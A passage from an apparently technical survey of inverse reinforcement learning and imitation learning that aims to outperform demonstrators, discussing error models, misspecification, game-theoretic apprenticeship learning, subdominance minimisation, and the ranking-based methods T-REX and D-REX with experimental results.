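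Christiano argues that making a model's predictions more accurate leads only to perfect mimicry of the chess player, including mistakes such as losing the queen. To play better than the player, the learner needs a model of the player's mistakes so that it can tell which moves to discard. Christiano therefore considers this error model the main part of the method. He doubts that writing one for people in general is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

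He does make an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Most experiments in this field are in narrow domains.

### The usual model of mistakes

The simple error model that researchers most often use is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses action a in state s with probability

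P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β Q*(s, b)) over all actions b)

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally, and β sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the expert almost always picks the best action. Suppose three chess moves give winning chances of 60%, 50% and 10%, and the last one gives away the queen. With β = 5, the player chooses them 59%, 36% and 5% of the time. With β = 20, the figures are 88%, 12% and less than 0.01%.

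Inverse reinforcement learning uses the formula in reverse, inferring the values of actions from how often the player chooses them. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' frequencies equals β times the difference in their values, so the learner treats a rare mistake as a serious one. The player's mistakes are therefore useful, because their frequencies show how bad they are. If the model is exactly right, the learner can recover the correct order of all policies in that environment, which it generally can't do by watching a perfect expert. Researchers rule out a player who wants to lose by assuming that β is positive. They need this assumption because, in a single decision, a negative β and the opposite reward would produce the same frequencies.

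### What happens when the model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from the Boltzmann formula are harmless. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert is still guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies if the expert's most frequent action in every situation is the best one. For experts who take every action at least occasionally, this condition is also necessary for the guarantee. A learner that assumes a perfect expert has no such guarantee if the expert departs from that model in any way.

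This is the condition under which a low-temperature copy of the expert plays perfectly. If the learner knows the expert's policy and may choose any reward, the formula gives the highest value to the expert's most frequent action. Optimising the inferred reward in the same environment therefore reproduces the low-temperature copy. To do better, the learner needs something extra, such as a short list of features that lets the learner apply evidence from one situation to another.

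Other errors in the model can matter much more. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies correctly and 0.5 means that it is nearly unrelated to the true reward. A wrong value of β does no harm. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5.

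For example, a learner that assumes γ = 0.99 treats the rewards with and without the queen charges as equivalent, so it may return either. If the true discount factor is 0.9, the charges no longer cancel: the penalty is 9 for losing the queen at once, but only about 0.9 for keeping it through a very long game. A policy trained on this reward with the true discount factor would protect the queen for its own sake. A smaller error in γ leaves a smaller difference for a given Φ, but Φ can be any size, so the distortion can be just as large. Errors about the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the learner believes that a move has two equally likely outcomes, and a reward adds 100 points to the first and subtracts 100 from the second. The learner expects these changes to cancel on average, but if the first outcome actually has a 51% chance, they add 2 points on average.

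Small errors in the observed behaviour can also obscure what the expert wanted. An expert with β = 1 who values one of two actions 0.001 more than the other chooses it 50.025% of the time. An expert with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. The two are almost impossible to tell apart, yet they rank every policy in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy rules out any guarantee better than the maximum error of 1.

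These are worst-case results, so they don't show that inference usually fails. An expert with strong preferences is not so close to indifference, and a designer can forbid rewards with enormous shaping terms. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of the problem, if the true reward is still among them. But a restriction can also make inference less reliable. In one example, Metelli and colleagues require the reward to depend only on the state, which lets the learner infer from the expert's choice which of two outcomes is better. If the estimated chance of one outcome moves from just above a half to just below it, the learner infers the opposite preference.

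### Declaring how good the demonstrators are

An alternative to modelling how people make mistakes is to state only how much the mistakes cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim and colleagues, takes this approach for a group of imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ, the most by which that person's return can fall short of the best possible return. The feasible reward set then contains every reward r for which

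(the best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ εₖ for every k

Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that nobody rules out. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set.

Suppose that a task has two equally common situations, each with two actions, A and B, and that A is right in both. The first specialist always chooses A in situation 1 and guesses in situation 2, and the second does the reverse. Each succeeds 75% of the time, so an honest bound is 25 percentage points. If exactly one action is right in each situation, there are four possible rewards:

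| Right action in situations 1 and 2 | First specialist's shortfall | Second specialist's shortfall | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| A and B | 25 | 75 | No |
| B and A | 75 | 25 | No |
| B and B | 75 | 75 | No |

Neither specialist's demonstrations alone identify the true reward, but together they rule out every other reward, and a policy that optimises the true one is right every time. This result depends on the specialists guessing outside their own fields. If each always chose B there instead, they would succeed 50% of the time, and with accurate bounds of 50 points the learner could not rule out the exact opposite of the true reward.

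Kim and colleagues prove two recovery theorems. Both assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any of the rewards that the learner is trying to recover, and both limit the gap, which is the most by which any remaining reward can misjudge the truly optimal policy. The first theorem is

gap ≤ the smallest value of ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε ) over all mixtures of the demonstrators

where d is the share of time that a mixture spends on each state-action pair, d* is the same for the optimal policy, and ε is the mixture's average bound. It is useful when some blend of the demonstrators already behaves almost optimally.

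The second theorem is meant for groups with no such blend, like the two specialists. It concerns every reward that gives the optimal policy a value wrong by more than δ. If each of these rewards conflicts in a particular way with a demonstrator whose declared bound is accurate to within δ, the gap is at most δ. This condition is very hard to meet, because the optimal policy must score higher than some demonstrator under each of these rewards. But a reward given only for an action that the optimal policy never takes gives that policy a return of zero, the lowest possible. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a gap smaller than the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such an action.

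They also compare their method with two ways of fitting a single reward to all the data. One finds the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely under a Boltzmann-style model, and the other fits rankings of the demonstrations. For each, they construct data on which their first theorem guarantees an almost perfect result but the single-reward method infers a badly wrong reward. In the first construction, one demonstrator almost always picks the right action and a crowd always picks the wrong one. The likelihood method fits the crowd's actions, while the feasible set relies on the good demonstrator's tight bound, however large the crowd is. The ranking example is less convincing because it includes a perfect demonstrator but leaves out the comparison between that demonstrator and the middling ones. The proofs show that both single-reward methods can fail, but they don't establish that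 either usually does.

### The experiments

The grid-world experiment uses a map of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals that can shorten the route to a goal. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knows them all. In the other, each knows a different single portal. The score is the amount by which the inferred reward misjudges the truly optimal policy, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better:

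| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for demonstrators who know one portal each are more interesting, because the feasible-set method combined twenty pieces of knowledge and no single demonstrator had them all. Kim and colleagues say that their second theorem predicts this. But an agent on this map can walk to a central cell and stand still, which takes up about 0.6 of its discounted time on average, so the theorem can't guarantee a gap below about 0.6. The improvement probably comes largely from how the method chooses among the remaining rewards. It picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known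 to be poor, which further assumes that the demonstrators are better than that policy. The method needs some rule of this kind, because a constant reward satisfies every bound and would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure.

The language-model experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and arithmetic problems that need up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the researchers checked whether the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The likelihood method averaged 32%, below the 50% reported for a constant reward. This is an easy test, because real demonstrators seldom label their own errors. Neither experiment trained a policy on the inferred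 reward and compared its return with the demonstrators', so the results are evidence that the inferred rewards are better but do not yet show that a policy trained on them would outperform the demonstrators.

### Where the bounds could come from

Both experiments set every bound to 0.1, for the demonstrator who knew all twenty portals and for those who knew one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true bounds may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. But when the reward is hidden, it isn't clear what should count as good performance. In the example of the two specialists, bounds of 75 points would be too loose and allow all four rewards, while bounds of 10 would be too tight and exclude them all, including the true one.

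The demonstrations can't show how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, because nobody has recorded that behaviour or observed the reward needed to measure the gap. The figure could come from a test on a similar task with a known score, from a physical limit such as the shortest time in which a robot arm could complete a movement, or from the judgement of someone who knows the demonstrators. Chess programs are an unusually good source. If a top program scores 95% against certain opponents and the player scores 60%, the player falls at least 35 percentage points short of the best possible result. But that calculation assumes that the player was trying to win, because it counts wins.

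## Policies that beat the expert under every plausible reward

A learner that can't tell what the expert wanted can still improve on the expert if some policy is better under every plausible reward. Suppose a recorded driver sometimes leaves the right lane and sometimes hits other cars. A policy that stays in the right lane more and collides less is better under any reward that favors the right lane and penalizes collisions, whatever the weights. Syed and Schapire (2007) turned this idea into an algorithm in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

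### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire start from Abbeel and Ng's setting, in which the hidden reward is a weighted sum of known features, and add one assumption. The designer must define each feature so that more of it is never bad, for example by measuring the avoidance of collisions instead of collisions. The hidden weights are then non-negative, and the designer can scale them to add up to one. In the game, the learner picks a policy π, an imaginary adversary picks the weights w, and the payoff is the learner's advantage over the expert. The value of the game is the largest advantage that the learner can guarantee:

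v* = max over π of { min over w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert) ] }

The learner may also choose a mixture of several policies, in which case it picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

The adversary's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the expert. The guaranteed advantage is therefore the smallest difference on any single feature. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0.4, 0.5) and an available policy achieves (0.6, 0.55). The differences are 0.2 and 0.05, so if the first feature has weight w₁, the advantage is

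0.2w₁ + 0.05(1 − w₁) = 0.05 + 0.15w₁

This is at least 0.05 for every allowed w₁, so the policy is better than the expert even though nobody knows the weights.

The value v* is never negative. Syed and Schapire prove this with von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that the value stays the same if the adversary moves first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the expert. Swapping the order also gives a useful way to read v*:

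v* = min over w of [ the best possible return under w − the expert's return under w ]

So v* is the expert's smallest shortfall from optimal performance over all allowed weights. If the expert is optimal under even one allowed choice of weights, v* is zero and no policy is certain to do better.

The guarantee also fails if the signs of the weights are unknown. In the example, the policy would lose to the expert by 0.2 if the adversary chose weights of (−1, 0). Any policy whose feature expectations differ from the expert's loses under some weights, so matching the expert is the only safe choice. This is why Abbeel and Ng's method matches features. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) shows that their method solves the same kind of game with weights chosen from a ball, which contains the negative of every weight vector in it.

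When a feature's sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend listing both the feature and its negative. One such pair reduces v* to zero, because no policy can exceed the expert on both. Some policies can still improve on the expert. If only the second feature's sign is unknown, a policy with feature expectations of (0.6, 0.5) never does worse than the expert, and does better if the first feature has any weight. But its worst-case advantage is zero, the same as for a policy that copies the expert, so the game's objective doesn't favor it over the copy.

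### Solving the game

The number of possible policies is usually far too large for the learner to list them all. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), avoids this by working with the features:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the current weights, and measure its feature expectations.
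3. Shrink the weight of each feature, by more if the policy compares well with the expert on it, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and return an equal mixture of the T policies.

The algorithm gives more relative weight to features on which the policy lags behind the expert, so later policies do more to improve them. Suppose the learner can choose policy A, with feature expectations of (0.9, 0.3), or policy B, with (0.3, 0.8). Neither beats the expert's (0.4, 0.5) on both features, but an equal mixture achieves the (0.6, 0.55) of the earlier example. At equal weights, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.55, so the algorithm starts with A. Because A lags on the second feature, that feature's weight rises, and B becomes the better choice once that weight passes about 55%. The algorithm then switches back and forth between the policies, and the mixture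 approaches 36% A and 64% B. This mixture beats the expert by 0.118 on each feature, which is the value of the game.

The advantage holds on average over many episodes. In any one episode the learner follows either A or B throughout, and one of them may be worse than the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the hidden weights.

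Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(learned policy) ≥ J(expert) + v* − ε

where ε covers the errors from having limited data, limited rounds, imperfect reinforcement learning and imperfect features. Abbeel and Ng's inequality kept the learner close to the expert in both directions, whereas this one has no upper limit. The number of rounds also grows more slowly, in proportion to ln k for k features instead of k ln k. The requirements are still heavy on paper. With three features, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and no other errors, the theorem asks for about 49,000 rounds and 96,000 demonstrations to keep ε at 0.3, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and far smaller ones may work in practice.

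Each round also requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Shani and colleagues replace this step with one small update to the policy and one to the weights, and their method performed about as well as GAIL on simulated control tasks. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar game between a reward player and a policy player, so the formulation is still in use.

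### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a simulator with a three-lane highway and three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert always drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They compared MWAL with a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
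|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The fast expert was already at top speed, so no policy could be better on every feature and v* was zero. The theorem guaranteed only that MWAL would do about as well as this expert, but MWAL more than halved the collisions. This is probably because the algorithm never reduces a feature's weight to exactly zero, so every policy it trains is rewarded at least slightly for avoiding other cars.

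In the last row, the learner had no demonstrations and looked for the policy with the best return under the worst weights. The resulting policy drove just like the one trained on the bad expert, so that expert's demonstrations apparently contributed nothing. All the improvement came from the designer's decision that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad.

Fixing the signs is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It rules out, before the learner sees any data, the possibility that the bad expert wanted to hit cars, like the "nasty" driver in Abbeel and Ng's experiment. If the expert did want to hit cars, the faithful copy would succeed where the MWAL policy failed.

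### Beating each demonstration separately

MWAL compares the learner with the expert's average, which is an easy test if many of the demonstrations are poor. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) sets the harder target of beating every demonstration on every feature.

Ziebart and colleagues measure features as costs, so lower is better. Behaviour Pareto-dominates a demonstration if its cost is no higher on any feature. Its total cost is then no higher, whatever non-negative weights the features are given. This holds even if the demonstrators disagree about the weights, because each demonstration is compared separately. They call a policy "78% superhuman" if it dominates 78% of human demonstrations.

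Dominating all of them may be impossible. One driver may be the fastest and another the smoothest, with no way to be both at once. Training therefore minimises subdominance, which measures how far the learner is from dominating a demonstration by a safe margin:

subdominance = the sum over features k of max{ 0, αₖ × [ fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration) ] + 1 }

Here fₖ is the total cost on feature k, and αₖ is a positive number that the algorithm adjusts during training. A feature contributes nothing once the learner's cost on it is lower than the demonstrator's by at least the margin, 1/αₖ.

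Suppose the costs are minutes of driving and number of hard stops, and both values of α are 0.5, giving a margin of 2. The learner's current route takes 20 minutes with 3 hard stops. A good demonstration took 21 minutes with 4 hard stops, so each feature contributes 0.5 × (−1) + 1 = 0.5 and the subdominance is 1. A poor demonstration took 30 minutes with 10 hard stops, and its subdominance is 0. Training therefore extends the learner's lead over the good demonstration, and the poor one has no effect. It would still have no effect if it had taken an hour. A learner that matched the average would aim for 25.5 minutes if the poor demonstration took 30 minutes and 40.5 if it took an hour.

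In each training round, the algorithm finds the behaviour that minimises cost under its current weights and identifies the demonstrations that this behaviour doesn't beat by the margin. It then adjusts the α values and raises the weights of the features on which the learner falls short. The margin prevents a trivial solution in which every α is zero, since each feature would then contribute 1.

The margin also helps the learner beat people it hasn't seen. A demonstration has positive subdominance if the policy doesn't dominate it or does so by less than the margin. Ziebart and colleagues prove that if N demonstrations are independent samples from a population, and n of them still have positive subdominance after training, the policy dominates on average at least a fraction 1 − n/N of new demonstrations. If n is 40 and N is 200, that fraction is 80%.

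### Pointing a cursor

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people, each of whom moved a computer cursor to a circular target 300 times. The six costs were squared distance from the target, squared velocity and squared acceleration, each summed over the movement and measured separately along and across the line to the target. The learned movements dominated 78% of the test demonstrations. Those from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward by treating the demonstrators as noisily rational, dominated 50%.

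Poor demonstrations caused much of the older method's trouble. When the researchers removed the slowest movements from its training data, its score rose to as much as 72%. The same cleaning gradually lowered the subdominance method's score, and once 70% of the data was gone, the older method was ahead. A slow movement is poor on some costs but may be excellent on velocity, so removing it can take away a demonstration the learner still needed to beat. When the researchers cleaned the test data the same way, the subdominance method stayed ahead throughout.

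The demonstrations come from real people, which is unusual in this field. But the test uses the same six costs as the training, so it can't show whether those costs capture what people want from a cursor. The experiment also used deterministic dynamics and a task whose best movement is easy to calculate. Memarrast and colleagues have since extended the method to classification, using measures of accuracy and fairness as the features.

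### Behaviour that the demonstrator would accept

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to calculate the best behaviour for each set of cost weights. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy directly to reduce subdominance. It can also compare short segments, so that it learns from the good part of a demonstration that is poor overall.

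The name comes from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. In the paper's model, a demonstrator accepts any behaviour whose cost is below some threshold, and neither the threshold nor the cost weights are known. The paper proves that behaviour with zero subdominance relative to a demonstration is acceptable to the person who gave it. Zero subdominance means a lower cost on every feature, and therefore a lower total cost for any non-negative weights. Since the demonstration's cost was below the threshold, the cost of the learner's behaviour is too.

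The researchers collected 100 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks from partly trained agents, plus a set from non-expert people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with a games controller. Although the method doesn't assume a single hidden reward, each task has one, and they used it to score the results. The comparison here is with a version of T-REX that used the same features and also received rankings of the demonstrations:

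| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX, same features | Subdominance policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 116 | 194 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 284 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 891 | 4,293 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −310 | 193 |

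The subdominance policy passes the average test on all six rows, but it passes the best-recording test only on Cartpole and HalfCheetah. Its lead over the human players is small compared with the standard deviation of their scores, which was 118. That result also depends on the variant of the method. The table shows the variant that trains in the simulator and compares whole trajectories. With the human data, the four other variants scored between −487 and 6.

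### When the list of features is incomplete

All these guarantees depend on the designer's features including everything that matters. Take the policy that beat the expert by (0.6, 0.55) to (0.4, 0.5), and suppose that the hidden reward also depends on keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The designer left this feature out. The expert scores 0.9 on it and the policy scores 0.2. With true weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the returns are

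expert: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.63

policy: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.425

The learner calculated that its policy would beat the expert, but the policy is about a third worse. It can do worse than the expert when the missing feature has more than about 7% of the weight, and it always does when that feature has more than about 22%.

Syed and Schapire's theorem allows for incomplete features. Its error term includes 2ε_R/(1 − γ), where ε_R is the largest gap in any state between the hidden reward and the best weighted sum of the listed features. With γ = 0.9, an ε_R of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed return by 1, a reduction that could easily exceed v*. But calculating ε_R requires knowing the hidden reward.

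Shah and colleagues measured the ratio of how often each policy dominated the demonstrations on the listed costs to how often one demonstration dominated another. The policy with the highest ratio sometimes earned a lower return than the demonstrators. On Walker, behavioural cloning had the highest ratio of any method, 8.73, but its return was 526 against the demonstrators' 891. On Lunar Lander with simulated demonstrators, a variant that learned its own features from comparisons between demonstrations had the highest ratio, 2.24, but its return was −269 against the demonstrators' 113. The listed costs for that task cover position, speed and angle, but not whether the craft crashed.

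Adding more features makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. The policy has to beat the expert on each new feature too, so v* can only fall or stay the same. If the designer had listed the safe distance, the adversary would have put all the weight on it and the game would have rejected the policy. With a long enough list, any competent expert is likely to be the best on some combination of features, and v* is then zero. Copying the expert's behaviour in full avoids this trade-off, because it also reproduces features that nobody listed.

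The signs can be wrong in a similar way. Driving faster may be good up to the speed limit and bad above it, so no single sign is correct for speed. The designer can split speed into two features, speed up to the limit and speed above it, but has to know where the limit is. This requires less knowledge than specifying the full reward, but it is harder in tasks less familiar than driving.

### Preparing for the worst reward

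*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) doesn't require the signs of the reward weights to be known. Like *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, it uses a declared bound ε on the expert's shortfall, and it keeps every set of weights that satisfies this bound. The learner then chooses the maximin policy, which has the highest worst-case return over the remaining weights. MWAL instead maximises the worst-case advantage over the expert, so the two methods can choose different policies.

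In Huang and colleagues' example, there are two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose another criterion, which is to minimise the largest possible shortfall from the best return. The three criteria lead to three different choices:

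| What the learner optimises in the worst case | Choice | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the expert | Top route | 100 | 70 |
| Return | Bottom route | 90 | 90 |
| Shortfall from the best return | Bottom route two-thirds of the time | 93.3 | 83.3 |

The maximin policy is the most cautious of the three, but it does worse than the expert if the first reward is the true one. It also depends on where each reward has its zero point. Subtracting 30 points from both routes under the first reward wouldn't change the difference between them. But the top route would then earn 70 under both rewards, while the bottom route would earn 60 under the first and 90 under the second, so the maximin policy would switch to the top route.

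The caution is more useful when the learner enters a new environment. Huang and colleagues trained an agent on demonstrations from an expert who had crossed four types of terrain, then placed it on a larger map with a fifth. The demonstrations gave no evidence about the fifth type, so the worst remaining reward assigned it a penalty, and the agent avoided it completely. It used the other four in roughly the same proportions as the expert. In a second experiment, an agent balancing a pole on a cart avoided two unfamiliar blocks until it received demonstrations from another expert who had passed one of them safely. Neither experiment shows an agent outperforming its expert. If the fifth terrain had been a harmless shortcut, the agent would have missed it. The method also needs the new terrain to be listed as a separate feature. If the agent's sensors had classed it as one of the familiar types,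 the agent would have crossed it.

Worst-case reasoning helps little when the plausible rewards differ too much. In a small experiment, Lazzati and Metelli gave a learner six pieces of feedback from a simulated person and had it estimate how much more that person would value one policy than another. The true difference was 0.39, but rewards consistent with the feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner couldn't tell which policy the person preferred. Its safest estimate, the midpoint of 0.2, could have been off by as much as 0.82.

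In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli add that worst-case policies can be slow to compute and depend on an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards. They propose averaging over the plausible rewards instead. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) balances average performance against risk. Averaging can favour a policy that is much better than the expert under most rewards but slightly worse under a few, which the game rules out. However, averaging requires a probability for each reward, which the demonstrations alone can't provide.

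## Learning a reward from better and worse demonstrations

Syed and Schapire's method works because a designer states in advance which features are good. A ranking of the demonstrations can provide similar information, since it shows what changes as the behaviour gets better. Take the careful and bolder driving policies, whose feature expectations for right-lane driving and collisions were (8, 0.5) and (9, 2). If someone ranks the careful one higher, the weights must satisfy

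8w₁ + 0.5w₂ > 9w₁ + 2w₂, which means that w₂ < −⅔w₁

If right-lane driving earns 1 point per unit, a unit of collisions must therefore carry a penalty of more than 0.67 points. Brown and colleagues built T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) on this idea. T-REX uses a neural network to learn the reward directly from the recorded states or screen images, so it doesn't need a list of features or their signs.

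### How T-REX works

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. The learner needs the states in each one, but not the actions.
2. A neural network gives each state a reward. The sum of these rewards over a demonstration is its predicted return, Ĵ.
3. Training adjusts the network until higher-ranked demonstrations have higher predicted returns.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the inferred reward, with no further human input.

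The third step uses a pairwise ranking loss. When demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the network's probability for that order is

P(j is better) = exp(Ĵⱼ) ÷ [ exp(Ĵᵢ) + exp(Ĵⱼ) ]

and the loss is −ln P. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to a choice between two recordings instead of two actions. If the predicted returns are 2 for the better demonstration and 1 for the worse one, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the network had them the wrong way round, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would raise the rewards of states in the better demonstration and lower those in the worse one. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training therefore moves away from it as soon as there is a ranking to explain.

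A dozen demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes screen images as input. Brown and colleagues therefore trained on short clips. They picked two demonstrations at random, took a clip from each, and labeled the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. For most of their Atari games, they made 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. Some labels were wrong, because a good game can include a poor stretch. In the Atari experiments, the clip from the better game also had to start no earlier than the clip from the worse game. This improved the results, probably because it trained the network to reward progress through the game. The researchers also hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't use them.

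The method can outperform its demonstrators if the network learns to reward whatever increases with rank, and the reward keeps increasing beyond the best recording. Suppose three recordings show a robot travelling 5, 10 and 15 metres. A reward for forward speed is consistent with the ranking, and a policy that optimises it could travel further than 15 metres.

### Results with true and human rankings

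In the main Atari experiments, the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent at 12 stages of its training and were ranked by their true scores. Brown and colleagues then repeated the experiment with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched two games side by side and chose the better performance. The researchers collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one, leaving out ties and pairs where most workers were unsure.

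| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

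T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with the true ranking, and in five with the workers' ranking. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs. The paper's main text gives the workers' accuracy as between 63% and 88%, but its full results include a lower figure for Enduro, where the policy scored almost nothing. Label accuracy doesn't explain every failure. T-REX did well on Beam Rider with labels barely more accurate than Enduro's, but it lost heavily at Pong, where four out of five labels were right.

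Hero is the clearest failure, where T-REX scored zero even with a perfect ranking. The player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies, and Brown and colleagues suggest that this was too complex for the inferred reward to extrapolate. They found the same weakness when T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). But it did worse than the best human in two maze games with several objectives, Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (zero against 2,600).

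On simulated robots, T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of eight settings. It learned to cover 46.9 units with HalfCheetah from the nine worst recordings, the longest of which covered 12.5. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199. The robot in those recordings was crawling, and T-REX learned to crawl faster rather than to run. In the eighth setting, a four-legged robot called Ant covered only 7.3 units, while the best of its 40 demonstrations covered 54.6. The policies also received the simulator's own penalty for using large forces, so part of the true reward was known. That penalty doesn't make a robot move forward, so T-REX had to learn that goal from the ranking of the demonstrations.

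Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot recordings by when the training agent produced them, rather than by their returns. The results were similar in most settings. A learner that can watch a novice practise might therefore need no explicit ranking, as long as the novice tends to improve.

### The Q*bert trick

The largest gain in the Atari table, on Q*bert, is also the hardest to interpret. T-REX scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, but its inferred reward matched the true score poorly on playthroughs that scored higher than the demonstrations. In Q*bert, a snake called Coily chases the player around a pyramid of cubes. Brown and colleagues found that the policy had learned a repeatable way to make Coily jump off the edge, which earned points each time and appeared in none of the demonstrations.

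If the hidden reward is the game's score, this is an improvement. But it is weak evidence that T-REX inferred what the demonstrator wanted, because the inferred reward didn't reliably score better games above good ones. If the people ranking the games had cared about clearing the pyramid, they might have considered a policy that repeated one trick a failure.

A later experiment by Brown and colleagues suggests one explanation. They trained an agent whose only reward was one point per time step, and it scored 17,074 on Q*bert. An agent can therefore do very well in this game without any information about the demonstrator's goal, as long as it is rewarded for continuing to play. T-REX's agents were rewarded for continuing to play in every Atari game, because the researchers converted each predicted reward to a positive number between 0 and 1 before training the policy.

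### D-REX: making a ranking out of noise

Many collections of demonstrations come without a ranking, and similar demonstrations are hard to rank. D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) avoids the need for human rankings by producing worse behaviour on purpose:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own action otherwise.
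3. Rank the resulting recordings by noise level, with the least noisy ones at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with the T-REX loss, and train a policy on it.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues started from ten unranked demonstrations and made 20 recordings at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. Noise should reveal what the demonstrator was controlling. For example, collisions are probably bad if they become more common as a driver's actions become more random, while the number of trees beside the road probably doesn't matter if it stays the same.

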